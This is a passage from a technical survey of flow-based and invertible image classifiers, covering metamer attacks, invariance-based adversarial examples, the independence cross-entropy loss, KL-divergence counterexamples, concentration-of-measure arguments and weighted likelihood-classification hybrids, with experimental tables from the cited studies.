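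For these first experiments, the group trained the network with the classification term alone (a generative weight of zero), so it was an invertible classifier but not a density model.

Its top-1 error on ImageNet, the share of images whose most probable label is wrong, was 29.5%. That is close to VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%) but well behind ResNet-50 (24.7%). The network was accurate enough for its faults to be worth studying, though it was not among the strongest classifiers of its time.

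The flow classifiers described earlier contain a similar split, though not by design. When all classes have the same variance, the label probabilities depend only on the components of $z$ along the differences between class means. For ten classes, these differences span at most nine dimensions. On CIFAR-10, the remaining 3,063 or more dimensions affect the density but not the label.

### Metameric sampling

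In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. Jacobsen and colleagues borrowed the word for different images that give a classifier the same logits. To make one from two images A and B:

1. Run A through the network $F$ and keep its logits, $z_s^A$.
2. Run B through the network and keep its nuisance variables, $z_n^B$.
3. Join the two parts and invert, $x_{\text{met}}=F^{-1}(z_s^A,z_n^B)$.

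The attack needs no search, only one pass through the inverse. In exact arithmetic the new image gets exactly the class probabilities of A.

On both MNIST and ImageNet, the results looked like B. If the logits captured everything that matters to the class, the results would have shown A's object with something of B's style or background. The evidence is sample images rather than a measured success rate, but the pattern in them is clear. A mixture of two latent vectors may not decode to a natural image, since such mixtures may never occur in real data, but the ImageNet metamers look close to natural apart from occasional coloured artefacts.

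In practice, the inverse is not always exact. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues showed in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) that affine coupling layers can shrink some directions so much that the inverse magnifies rounding errors out of control. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructed CIFAR-10 and SVHN images almost perfectly, but its reconstruction error was infinite for 37% of texture images and for every image of uniform noise. Coupling layers that shift without rescaling are more stable, and the ImageNet RevNet uses them in three of its four stages. Anyone can check a metamer by running it forward through the network and comparing the logits.

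Non-invertible networks can also be excessively invariant. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same kind of invariance in a ResNet-152 by using gradient descent to adjust an image until its 1,000 logits approximately matched those of another image. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea in neuroscience in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

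*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in ordinary classifiers. The method starts from one image, for example a goose, and moves towards another, such as a terrier. At each step it removes the component of the movement along the gradient of the loss, so that the model's confidence hardly changes, and adds a small correction to restore any confidence lost. The end result looks like the terrier, but a ResNet-50 still labels it a goose. Over about 1,000 source images with five targets each, the model's confidence in the original class averaged 0.96 along the straight line from source to end result.

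For this ResNet-50, the largest pixel difference between the final image and the target image averaged 0.046 of the brightness range, or about 12/255. The "blind spot" of the goose is therefore also an ordinary small-perturbation attack on the terrier. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (one trained on attacked images), the average was 0.746, which is too large to count as a small perturbation.

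### The independence cross-entropy loss

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual cross-entropy loss. It rewards a network for putting label information into the logits, but not for removing a second copy from the nuisance variables. Mutual information, written $I(y;z_s)$, measures how much the logits reveal about the label. An invertible network preserves information, so the total splits in two ways:

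$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s)=I(y;z_n)+I(y;z_s\mid z_n)$$

For ten equally common digits that are always legible, $I(y;x)=\log_2 10\approx3.32$ bits. The logits can hold all 3.32 bits while the nuisance variables also hold the same information. Such a classifier makes no mistakes on ordinary images, but an attacker can alter the copy in the nuisance variables without changing the logits.

The independence cross-entropy loss tries to remove the second copy. It adds a nuisance classifier $q$, a separate network that predicts the label from $z_n$ alone:

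$$\min_F\max_q\;\bigl[-\log p(y\mid z_s)+\log q(y\mid z_n)\bigr]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification term. Training adjusts $q$ to increase the second term by predicting the label well from $z_n$, and adjusts $F$ to decrease it by making $z_n$ uninformative about the label. Because $F$ is invertible, it cannot delete the label information, so it has to organize $z$ so that the logits are needed to recover the label.

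The group also added a likelihood term, essentially $-\log p(z_n)-\log|\det J|$ with a learned Gaussian for each nuisance variable, to stabilize training and encourage independence between $z_s$ and $z_n$. Behrmann and colleagues attribute the stabilizing effect to the log-determinant, which is the sum of the logarithms of the factors by which $F$ stretches space in different directions. Because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, the term strongly discourages the near-zero factors that make an inverse explode, at least around the training data.

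The theorem behind the loss concerns a shift from the training distribution to an adversarial one. It assumes that:

- training succeeded completely, so $I(y;z_n)=0$ on the training distribution;
- the shift does not make $z_n$ more informative about the label;
- under the shift, knowing $z_n$ does not make $z_s$ more informative about the label than it is alone.

With the subscript "adv" for the shifted distribution, the first two assumptions give $I_{\text{adv}}(y;z_n)=0$. The second way of splitting the total and the third assumption then give

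$$I_{\text{adv}}(y;x)=I_{\text{adv}}(y;z_s\mid z_n)\le I_{\text{adv}}(y;z_s)$$

The logits cannot contain more label information than the image they come from, so the two sides are equal, and the logits contain all the label information in the shifted image. The published theorem has the *training* distribution's $I(y;x)$ on one side. This proof supports that stronger claim only if the shift leaves the label as recoverable as before.

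Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem does not guarantee accuracy, because the logits can keep all the information about the class while the predictions are wrong. For example, if an attack makes the network label every 3 a 5 and every 5 a 3, the logits still determine the digit, but all of those labels are wrong. The theorem therefore gives no protection against perturbation-based attacks. Its second assumption also places restrictions on the attacker that real attackers need not obey.

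### Testing the repair

The first assumption did not hold in the group's own MNIST experiment. After training, they fitted a new classifier to the nuisance variables. For the network trained with plain cross-entropy, this classifier had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the logits' 0.39%. With the new loss, its error rose to 27.7%, while the logits' error was 0.38%.

Jacobsen and colleagues took this to mean that little class information remained in the nuisance variables. But predictions from those variables were still right 72% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing among ten digits. By Fano's inequality, which bounds information from error rates, the variables contained at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the digit.

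The metamers looked better than one would expect from this number. When the group kept the logits fixed and gradually moved the nuisance variables towards those of another image, only the style of the digit changed. Perhaps style itself helps identify the digit, since a 1 needs less ink than an 8.

For a numerical test of the whole approach, the group built shiftMNIST, which plants an easy clue in the training images and takes it away at test time. In the binary version, the position of a single pixel at the left edge encodes the digit, and the test images lack this pixel. In the textured version, each digit has its own type of background texture, and the test images pair digits and textures at random. These are the error rates on the altered test images:

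| Model and loss | Binary | Textured |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Fully invertible RevNet, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Fully invertible RevNet, independence cross-entropy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

All three made almost no errors while the clue was present. The group's headline improvement of up to 38 percentage points compares the last row with the first, so it combines a change of loss with a change of architecture. With the same architecture, the new loss lowers the error rate by about 22 points on the binary version and 14 on the textured one. That is a real gain, but the network still performs poorly, misreading a third of clean, legible digits because one pixel is missing.

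The failure may also depend on the training data, not only on the loss. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, reproduced the binary failure with a ResNet-20 and plain cross-entropy. They then kept only training digits close to the average of their class. As the digits became more uniform, the network began to use them, and eventually it ignored the pixel. A network trained with cross-entropy seems to rely on whichever clue is easiest to learn, which depends on the data.

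Jacobsen and colleagues also demonstrated the new loss only on MNIST and its variants. The ImageNet experiments show the problem in networks trained with cross-entropy, but don't show that the new loss fixes it there. Jacobsen and colleagues did not test the network trained with the new loss against small-norm gradient attacks, as Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. For flows, the evidence on small-norm attacks comes from later tests on Glow classifiers.

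### The trade-off between invariance and sensitivity

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that a classifier that resists small perturbations can be more vulnerable to invariance-based attacks, which they limit to changes within a budget $\varepsilon$.

Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different true class. A classifier whose label stays constant for all changes up to $\varepsilon>\varepsilon^*(x)$ must misclassify that changed image. A smaller $\varepsilon$ leaves room for the usual attacks, because some changes larger than $\varepsilon$ do not affect the true class. The group's ImageNet example replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple at an $L_2$ distance of 19, while random noise of the same $L_2$ size is barely visible. A distance measure that always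 ranked images of the same class as closer than images of other classes would avoid the dilemma, but it would also solve the classification task, because a nearest-neighbour rule using it could label every image correctly.

To test this on MNIST, the group found the nearest training image of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it within the budget. Forty people then labelled the results. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.4, the automatic attack changed the human label for 37 of 100 images. Edits that one of the researchers made by hand changed the label 88% of the time.

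On the successful images, an undefended ResNet-18 agreed with the human label 51% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed only 16% of the time. The figure was 18% for Schott and colleagues' classifier, an early success of the generative approach that uses a separate autoencoder for each digit. Under a different attack, which changes a few pixels by any amount, that classifier agreed with the human label 58% of the time, compared with 80% for the undefended network. Each percentage is based on only a few dozen images, but the results count against the idea that modelling the input makes a classifier rely on what people see. Part of the autoencoder classifier's well-known robustness seems to have been excessive invariance.

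Even a mathematical proof of robustness does not help if the perturbation budget is wrong. One defence was proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, it kept the original label 96% of the time, consistent with that proof, but its labels matched people's on only 63%. On the hand-edited images, they matched on only 12%.

The conflict is unavoidable only when the budget is large enough to change the true class. But in the experiments, even adversarial training with budgets below 0.1 made networks more vulnerable to invariance-based attacks. Balasubramanian and colleagues found mixed results on ImageNet. They averaged a model's confidence in the original class over triangles whose corners were a source image and two of its blind spots. Adversarial training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50, but lowered it from 0.68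 to 0.59 for DeiT-S, a transformer.

Rauter and colleagues tried training against both kinds of attack at once, using a small convolutional network on MNIST. They measured accuracy under projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.3, and on the hand-edited images from Tramèr and Behrmann's group:

| Training | Clean images | Gradient attack | Invariance attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
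| Adversarial, perturbations only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, both kinds at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds gives a better compromise than training on perturbations alone, but it does not match the best score in either column. It also needed people to relabel 500 altered images, because the automatic procedure often labeled them incorrectly.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studies a related attack that adds so much visible noise that the object becomes unrecognisable, while the model keeps its original label at almost full confidence. The resulting images usually don't resemble another class, so they fall outside the stricter definition. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with 45% robust accuracy was no harder to attack this way than an undefended one. A detector based on the network's internal features flagged every such image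 until Borji adapted the attack to evade it.

### A later version without the flow

Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran the closest later test of the independence idea in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, using an autoencoder instead of an invertible network. The autoencoder splits its representation into a part for the label and a nuisance part. A decoder is trained to rebuild the image from both parts, and, as in the earlier loss, an opposing classifier is trained to predict the label from the nuisance part. Giving up exact invertibility let them use standard architectures and go beyond MNIST.

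On CIFAR-10, the method cut the average error on images with corruptions such as noise, blur and fog from 16.0% to 12.3%, and the error on clean images from 6.1% to 5.0%. The gains under corruption were much smaller on ImageNet, where a standard error score fell from 65.9 to 65.2 for the smaller of two transformers.

For adversarial robustness, they used randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of an input and certifies a distance within which the resulting label cannot change. At an $L_2$ distance of 0.1, slightly below the 0.13 that Fetaya and colleagues allow their attacks on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 56.8%, against 39.6% for a similar model without the nuisance part. This is the best evidence that separating nuisance from class information can help against small perturbations. But the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier,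 and the training combines the nuisance game with several other losses, so the result does not show how a flow trained with independence cross-entropy would perform under a direct gradient attack.

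## The argument that maximum likelihood neglects the class

Jacobsen and colleagues argued that the classification loss causes invertible classifiers to ignore information in the input. A year later, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues criticized the likelihood term instead, arguing that it barely penalizes a model for getting the label wrong. They also proved that a model can achieve nearly optimal likelihood and still make confident mistakes on attacked inputs to which it assigns a high density.

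### What a label is worth

The loss for a labelled image splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(x,y)=-\log p(x)-\log p(y\mid x)$$

When classes are equally common, training a flow-based generative classifier on $-\log p(x\mid y)$ minimizes the equally weighted sum of the likelihood term, $-\log p(x)$, and the classification term, $-\log p(y\mid x)$, because this sum differs from the training loss only by a constant.

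The second part of the loss is $\log_2 10\approx3.32$ bits for a model that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, whatever the image, and zero for a perfect classifier. The Glow classifier that Fetaya and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with this loss scored 3.47 bits per dimension, or about 10,660 bits for an image of 3072 values. Going from uniform guessing to perfect classification would therefore reduce the loss by about 0.03%, or 0.001 bits per dimension, which is too little to show up in results reported to two decimal places.

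This comparison somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, since much of the 10,660 bits is randomness that no model could predict. Comparing the label with the differences between models is fairer. Glow beats RealNVP by about 430 bits per image, so an improvement less than a hundredth that size in predicting pixels raises the likelihood as much as all the class information does. If a network's capacity is limited, likelihood training will tend to use it to predict pixels.

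The argument predates deep learning. *Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt, 1997) gave the same decomposition for Bayesian networks, which represent a joint distribution as a graph of dependencies. It noted that as the number of input attributes grows, the second part stays about the same size while the first grows and comes to dominate. In the paper's experiments, networks chosen by a likelihood-based score beat naive Bayes, a much simpler model, on some datasets and lost to it on others. The paper addressed this by making every attribute depend directly on the class. A flow with one Gaussian per class already has such a link, because the class sets the mean of every latent value, but training can leave those means close together.

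Class labels also make little difference to the likelihood of models that generate images one pixel at a time. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) tested this on ImageNet, where a thousand-way label is worth about 0.003 bits per dimension for a small colour image. It reports that supplying the label made no big difference to the likelihood, although the generated pictures looked much better. In *PixelCNN++* (2017), a class-conditional model of CIFAR-10 was harder to keep from overfitting and reached 2.94 bits per dimension. Fetaya and colleagues cite this as a case where adding the label made the likelihood slightly worse.

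Confident mistakes add to the problem, because the penalty for them has no upper limit. Suppose a model is right on 80% of images with near certainty, and on the other 20% gives the true label a probability of 0.00001. The penalty for each mistake is 16.6 bits, so the average penalty is 3.32 bits, the same as if the model ignored the classes altogether. Fetaya and colleagues suspected that this penalty leads a flow to mix its classes together. They tried replacing the latent Gaussians with heavier-tailed distributions, which penalize outliers less, and saw no significant difference. They also list label smoothing, which caps the penalty, among the ideas that failed. The penalty may contribute to the problem, but softening it was not enough to fix it.

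The decomposition shows that neglecting the class adds little to a model's loss, but it does not show that a model will neglect it. Trained with the plain likelihood loss, the group's Glow labelled 56.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. On MNIST it labelled 96.9% correctly, although the label accounts for only about 0.3% of the loss there. How much class information a flow learns evidently depends on the data as well as on the label's share of the loss.

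### Why a wrong label does not look wrong

Even if a flow classifies well, its class densities might help catch the mistakes it does make, because a photograph of a frog should have a very low density under the truck class. Whether this works depends on how much lower that density is than the photograph's density under the frog class.

With $C$ equally common classes, the right class gets a probability of at least $1-\delta$ if its log-likelihood exceeds that of every other class by

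$$\log C+\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

For ten classes and $\delta=0.00001$, this is $2.3+11.5=13.8$ nats, or about 20 bits. Fetaya and colleagues give it as "about 6", which is the same quantity in base-10 logarithms. A classifier can therefore assign 99.999% probability to "frog" when the image's log-density under "truck" is only about 20 bits lower than under "frog".

Ordinary images differ from one another in likelihood by far more than this. The group's CIFAR-10 classifiers averaged about 3.54 bits per dimension, and 21.4% of the test images scored above the rejection threshold of 4, which makes them over 1,400 bits less likely than the average image. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 1,800 bits, and a penalty of 20 bits would move an average image by less than half a percentile. Fetaya and colleagues plotted the likelihoods of the test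 images under the right label and under the most probable wrong one, and the gap was much smaller than the variation between images.

Pushing an average image over the threshold by changing only its label would take a gap of about 1,400 bits, which means the model would have to give the wrong label a probability of around $10^{-425}$. These classifiers get 16% of their test images wrong, so they should not be that confident. If they were, their classification loss would be enormous on every image they got wrong.

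By the same arithmetic, an attack that turns a frog into a truck has to shift the *difference* between two class scores by a little over 20 bits. If it leaves the rest of the density unchanged, the attacked image is about as likely under the truck class as the original was under the frog class. A detector could still flag the attack if the perturbation itself lowered $p(x)$, as faint noise does.

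Much of the variation in likelihood between images comes from their complexity. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compared the log-likelihoods from a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 with the sizes of the images compressed as PNG files. Across twelve datasets, the correlation was −0.94. The datasets ranged from single-colour squares to random noise, which inflates the correlation, but the relationship also held in a controlled test. When the group simplified random noise by averaging it over larger and larger blocks of pixels, the likelihood rose at each step.

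Subtracting the compressed size from the model's cost for each image removes much of this variation. In Serrà and colleagues' tests, it raised the ROC-AUC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images from 8% to 95%. It can't do the same for wrong labels. The ideal correction for an image's overall likelihood would be to subtract $\log p(x)$ itself, and by Bayes' rule

$$\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x)=\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y)$$

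When the classes are equally common, only the classifier's confidence in the label remains, up to a constant, and the attacker has manipulated that confidence.

### A nearly perfect model that fails

Perhaps these are only the faults of mediocre density models, and a good enough one would be safe. Fetaya and colleagues answer this with a counterexample. They measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between two densities:

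$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb E_{p}\left[\log\frac{p(x,y)}{q(x,y)}\right]$$

Maximum likelihood minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ is the true data distribution and $q$ is the model, because only the expected loss $-\log q(x,y)$ depends on the model. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, penalizes a model for putting probability where there is no data. Both divergences are small in the counterexample.

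Gilmer and colleagues had used two concentric spheres to show that an attacker can fool a classifier without leaving the data distribution. Fetaya and colleagues considered this inconclusive for generative classifiers, because the density of the right class might fall without that of any other class rising, which a detector would flag. The two spheres also don't overlap, so an imperfect model can have an infinite divergence from the data. Their own construction therefore gives the classes a small overlap.

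Write $U(a,b)$ for the uniform distribution over points whose distance from the origin is between $a$ and $b$, in $d$ dimensions. Two equally common classes have the densities

$$p(x\mid0)=\lambda_1U(0,1)+(1-\lambda_1)\,U(1,1+\Delta)$$

$$p(x\mid1)=\lambda_2U(0,1)+(1-\lambda_2)\,U(2,3)$$

The mixture shares $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ say how much of each class lies in the inner ball (they have nothing to do with the generative weight $\lambda$). The model is exactly right about class 1. For class 0 it replaces the mixture with one uniform distribution over the ball and the shell around it:

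$$q(x\mid0)=U(0,1+\Delta),\qquad q(x\mid1)=p(x\mid1)$$

With $d=200$, $\Delta=0.1$, $\lambda_1=0.005$ and $\lambda_2=0.00005$, the ball of radius 1.1 has $1.1^{200}\approx190$ million times the volume of the ball of radius 1, so nearly all of its volume is in the shell. In the data, 0.5% of class 0 lies in the inner ball, but the model assigns that ball only about five billionths of the class's probability.

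That error is what makes the model vulnerable. In the inner ball the true probability of class 0 is

$$p(0\mid x)=\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}\approx99.0\%$$

while the model's is

$$q(0\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\lambda_2(1+\Delta)^d}\approx0.01\%$$

The model is wrong there and almost certain of its answer. These are the three regions:

| Distance from origin | Share of all data | True probability of class 0 | Model's probability of class 0 | Model density (shell = 1) |
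|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.25% | 99.0% | 0.01% | 9,500 |
| 1 to 1.1 | 49.75% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 50.00% | 0% | 0% | about $10^{-87}$ |

Every point in the shell is within 0.1 of the inner ball, so an attacker can move it straight inwards until it crosses the boundary. The true class almost certainly remains 0, but the model now predicts 1 with 99.99% confidence. The attack works on 49.75% of all data and cuts the model's accuracy from 99.75% to about 50%. The model's density at the point rises by a factor of about 9,500 as it moves, so a threshold that rejects unlikely inputs would never reject the altered point if it accepted the original.

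The divergences are nevertheless tiny. Class 1 contributes nothing because the model has it exactly right. For class 0,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\lambda_1\log\bigl(\lambda_1(1+\Delta)^d\bigr)+(1-\lambda_1)\log\frac{1-\lambda_1}{1-(1+\Delta)^{-d}}$$

The first term is $0.005\times13.76=0.069$ nats and the second is −0.005, which makes 0.064. Averaged over the two classes, the divergence is 0.032. In the other direction, class 0 gives about $-\log(1-\lambda_1)=0.005$, and the average is 0.0025. Both are well below 0.1. (The published proof leaves out the averaging over classes, so its bounds are valid but looser than they need be.)

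In the inner ball the model underestimates the density of class 0 by a factor of 950,000. The divergence counts only the logarithm of that factor, 13.8, and only for the 0.5% of the class that lies there. Bayes' rule uses the full factor. As the dimension grows, the factor grows exponentially while its logarithm grows linearly, so there is always room for a small divergence and a confident mistake together. To keep both divergences below $\varepsilon$ and all the confidences above $1-\delta$, it is enough to set $\lambda_2=\lambda_1\delta/(1-\delta)$ and choose a $\lambda_1$ with

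$$\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right)^2\frac{1}{(1+\Delta)^d}<\lambda_1<\frac{\varepsilon}{d\log(1+\Delta)}$$

for small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\Delta=0.1$, such a value exists from about 150 dimensions upwards. In the 3072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, even $\Delta=0.01$ is enough. In two dimensions, with the mixture shares used above, the model would classify the inner ball correctly.

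### What the counterexample rules out

The counterexample shows that a small KL divergence alone does not guarantee that a generative classifier will resist or detect attacks. It does not show how often trained models fail, because Fetaya and colleagues chose the data and the model by hand, and a training algorithm might not stop at such a model. Among 10,000 training points of class 0, about 50 would lie in the inner ball, and each would add almost 14 nats to the loss. A flexible model trained for long enough could correct the error.

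Real flows are also much less accurate than the model in the counterexample, whose divergence from the data is 0.05 bits. The expected losses of two models differ by exactly the difference in their divergences from the data. Glow scores 3.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and the class-conditional PixelCNN++ scores 2.94, so Glow's divergence must be at least about 1,200 bits. If a model as accurate as the one in the counterexample can fail, a good likelihood score is no evidence that Glow is safe. But the counterexample doesn't explain any particular failure of Glow either, because Glow's much larger errors could be the cause.

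The claim that the attack is undetectable also needs a qualification. The inner ball holds only 0.25% of the data, and its density is far higher than anywhere else. A two-sided typicality test with an upper cut-off just above the density of the shell would therefore reject those clean points and catch every attack. Replacing the outer region of class 1 with a separate ball of radius about 1.05, centred well away from the origin, defeats this test. The two balls then have the same density, and neither divergence changes. Half of all clean data now have the same density as the attacked points, so no rule based on density alone can reject the attacks without also rejecting half of the clean data.

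Even a divergence of zero would not make low density a generally reliable sign of trouble. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) explains that densities depend on how the input is represented. For example, let $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1, so all values have equal density. If one records $u=x^2$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2\sqrt u)$, and values near 1 look less likely than values near 0, though the data haven't changed. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that likelihood-based anomaly detection relies on strong assumptions that its users rarely state. Class probabilities don't have this problem, because the change-of-variables factor cancels in Bayes' rule.

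### Whether the fault lies in the model or the data

Fetaya and colleagues say that their construction depends on the geometry of the data, not on any learning method. They ask whether vulnerability comes from the model or is "an inherent issue with the data".

In their own example, the mistake comes from the model. A simple rule could predict class 0 for every point within 1.55 of the origin and class 1 for the rest. It would misclassify only the class 1 points in the inner ball, which make up one in 40,000 of all data points, and no attack smaller than 0.45 would change its prediction on any other point. The high-dimensional geometry means that the model's mistake barely lowers its likelihood, but it doesn't force any classifier to make that mistake.

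Concentration of measure may make classifiers of some high-dimensional data vulnerable to attack. In distributions with this property, every region of moderate probability lies close to almost all of the remaining probability. For example, in a standard Gaussian with 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, a typical point is 28 from the centre, but at least 95% of the probability lies within 3.3 of any region that contains 5% of it. If a classifier errs on such a region, an attacker can cause an error by making a small change to almost any input. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth generative model produces the data and derives upper limits on the robustness of every possible classifier.

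In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume is exponentially small in the dimension. This condition doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, since two classes might occupy the same small region. But if each class concentrates on its own small region and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. The shell example, suitably rescaled, meets this stronger condition. The proof doesn't provide a general method for learning such a classifier, and Pal and colleagues note that it is compatible with results on how hard the learning can be.

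One can measure whether real images are like the Gaussian. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) made the first general attempt and concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) strengthened the result in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They searched for a region that contains 5% of CIFAR-10 images, about the error rate of a good classifier, and has as few other images as possible close to it. When they added every image within an $L_\infty$ distance of 8/255, the best region they found grew to only 6.3% of images, compared with 18.1% for the earlier method. So the distribution of CIFAR-10 images does not rule out a classifier with 5% ordinary error and almost 94% robust accuracy.

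This result shows only that such a classifier exists. The hypothetical classifier misclassifies just one isolated group of images, and Prescott and colleagues, who build it from the true labels, say that it may not be learnable. Zhang and Evans (2021) develop this objection in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*. With two Gaussian classes, the ideal error region lies far from the boundary between them, where any sensible classifier would be right. Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on ambiguous images. Zhang and Evans therefore used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set that several people had labelled, and required the error region to be about as ambiguous as the errors of the best existing models. Their estimates of the achievable robustness were much lower, and they concluded that ambiguous images may explain more of the vulnerability than concentration does.

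Current evidence suggests that the geometry of CIFAR-10 does not explain why a classifier would fail on nearly every attacked image, although it may well prevent a learned classifier from reaching 94%. None of these studies examined flows, but the limits they report apply to any classifier.

### A guarantee from smoothness

Guarantees for generative classifiers are possible under assumptions other than a small divergence. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) proved one in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* for classifiers built from diffusion models, which learn to remove Gaussian noise from images. To score a class, the classifier adds noise to the image many times, has the model reconstruct the original conditioned on that class, and averages the errors. The average gives a lower bound on $\log p(x\mid y)$, which replaces the exact value in Bayes' rule.

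The averaging makes the classifier smooth. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the noisy copies of the new image overlap heavily with those of the old one, so the averages can't change abruptly. Chen and colleagues use this to bound the classifier's Lipschitz constant by a value that does not grow with the dimension of the image. The model in the shell example has no such bound, because its probability for class 0 drops from 100% to 0.01% at the surface of the inner ball, however short the step across it.

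The basic guarantee cannot certify an $L_2$ distance above 0.39, and the average in practice was 0.156, slightly more than the 0.13 that Fetaya and colleagues allow on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues certified much larger distances by adapting the classifier to noisy images and applying randomized smoothing. They certified 82.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at a distance of 0.25 and 70.7% at 0.5, with 91.2% accuracy on clean images.

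That last figure also bears on the argument about the label's share of the loss, because the classifier used an off-the-shelf diffusion model and needed no separate discriminative classifier. Such models are usually trained on a bound on the likelihood, so likelihood-based training risks neglecting the class but does not always do so. The guarantee does not apply to Glow, which computes its density from a single pass over the exact image, with no averaging over noise to limit how fast the class probabilities can change.

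## The argument for a tuned weight between likelihood and classification

If a flow makes little use of the class because the label makes up only about 0.03% of its loss, the obvious remedy is to weight the label more heavily. On this view, likelihood training and classification are compatible, and tuning a single number, the generative weight $\lambda$, can correct the poor balance between them in the loss. Nalisnick and colleagues note that weighted losses were common in hybrid models before flows.

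The weight $\lambda$ matters in practice because a real network can't fit both terms of the loss perfectly, and $\lambda$ determines which one it fits less well. A model with unlimited capacity and data would reach the same solution for any $\lambda$ above zero, because the true distribution of images and labels minimizes both terms at once.

### The deep invertible generalized linear model

Nalisnick and colleagues call their hybrid model the deep invertible generalized linear model, after its Glow network and the linear head on top. They weighted the likelihood term by $\lambda$ because this improved performance in practice, and explained the weight by the difference in size between $x$ and $y$. The log-density of an image sums contributions from $D$ input values, whereas there is only one label. Setting $\lambda=1/D$ turns the sum into an average. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, the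 likelihood term is then about 1.7 nats per image and the classification term about 0.25, so the two are roughly similar in size.

The models used 16 Glow blocks for MNIST and 24 for SVHN. The table gives test results at different weights between likelihood and classification. Log loss is the average of $-\log p(y\mid x)$ in nats, which penalizes confident mistakes more than less confident ones.

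| $\lambda$ | MNIST error | MNIST log loss | MNIST bits/dim | SVHN error | SVHN log loss | SVHN bits/dim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67% | 0.082 | 81.80 | 4.26% | 0.225 | 15.40 |
| 0.01/D | 0.73% | 0.035 | 1.83 | – | – | – |
| 0.1/D | – | – | – | 4.86% | 0.260 | 3.35 |
| 1/D | 2.22% | 0.081 | 1.26 | 5.23% | 0.253 | 2.40 |
| 10/D | 4.01% | 0.145 | 1.25 | 7.27% | 0.268 | 2.23 |

On MNIST, raising the likelihood weight $\lambda$ from $0$ to $0.01/D$ adds only six mistakes per 10,000 digits and turns a useless density model into a usable one. The last increase, from $1/D$ to $10/D$, is a very poor trade because it nearly doubles the error rate and improves the density by only 0.01 bits per dimension, or about 8 bits for a 784-pixel image. On SVHN, the same increase lowers accuracy by two percentage points and gains about 520 bits per image.

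On SVHN, the largest weight in the table, $10/D$, is only about 1/300 of the weight that plain maximum likelihood gives the density. The group reports no results for $\lambda=1$.

A higher weight does help the model recognize unfamiliar inputs. With $\lambda=0$, the model assigns heavily overlapping densities to MNIST digits and NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. The densities separate clearly with $\lambda=0.01/D$. The rejection rule then catches nearly all the letters and outputs the overall label frequencies for them. The average entropy of the output on letters is 2.300 nats, close to the maximum of 2.303 for ten classes.

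The effect is more gradual for the model trained on SVHN. Its average output entropy on CIFAR-10 images is 1.00 nats at $\lambda=0$, 1.15 at $0.1/D$, 1.68 at $1/D$ and 2.14 at $10/D$. Detecting CIFAR-10 images with a model trained on SVHN is also easier than the reverse. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is not guaranteed to work in all settings, because flows can give unfamiliar images high densities.

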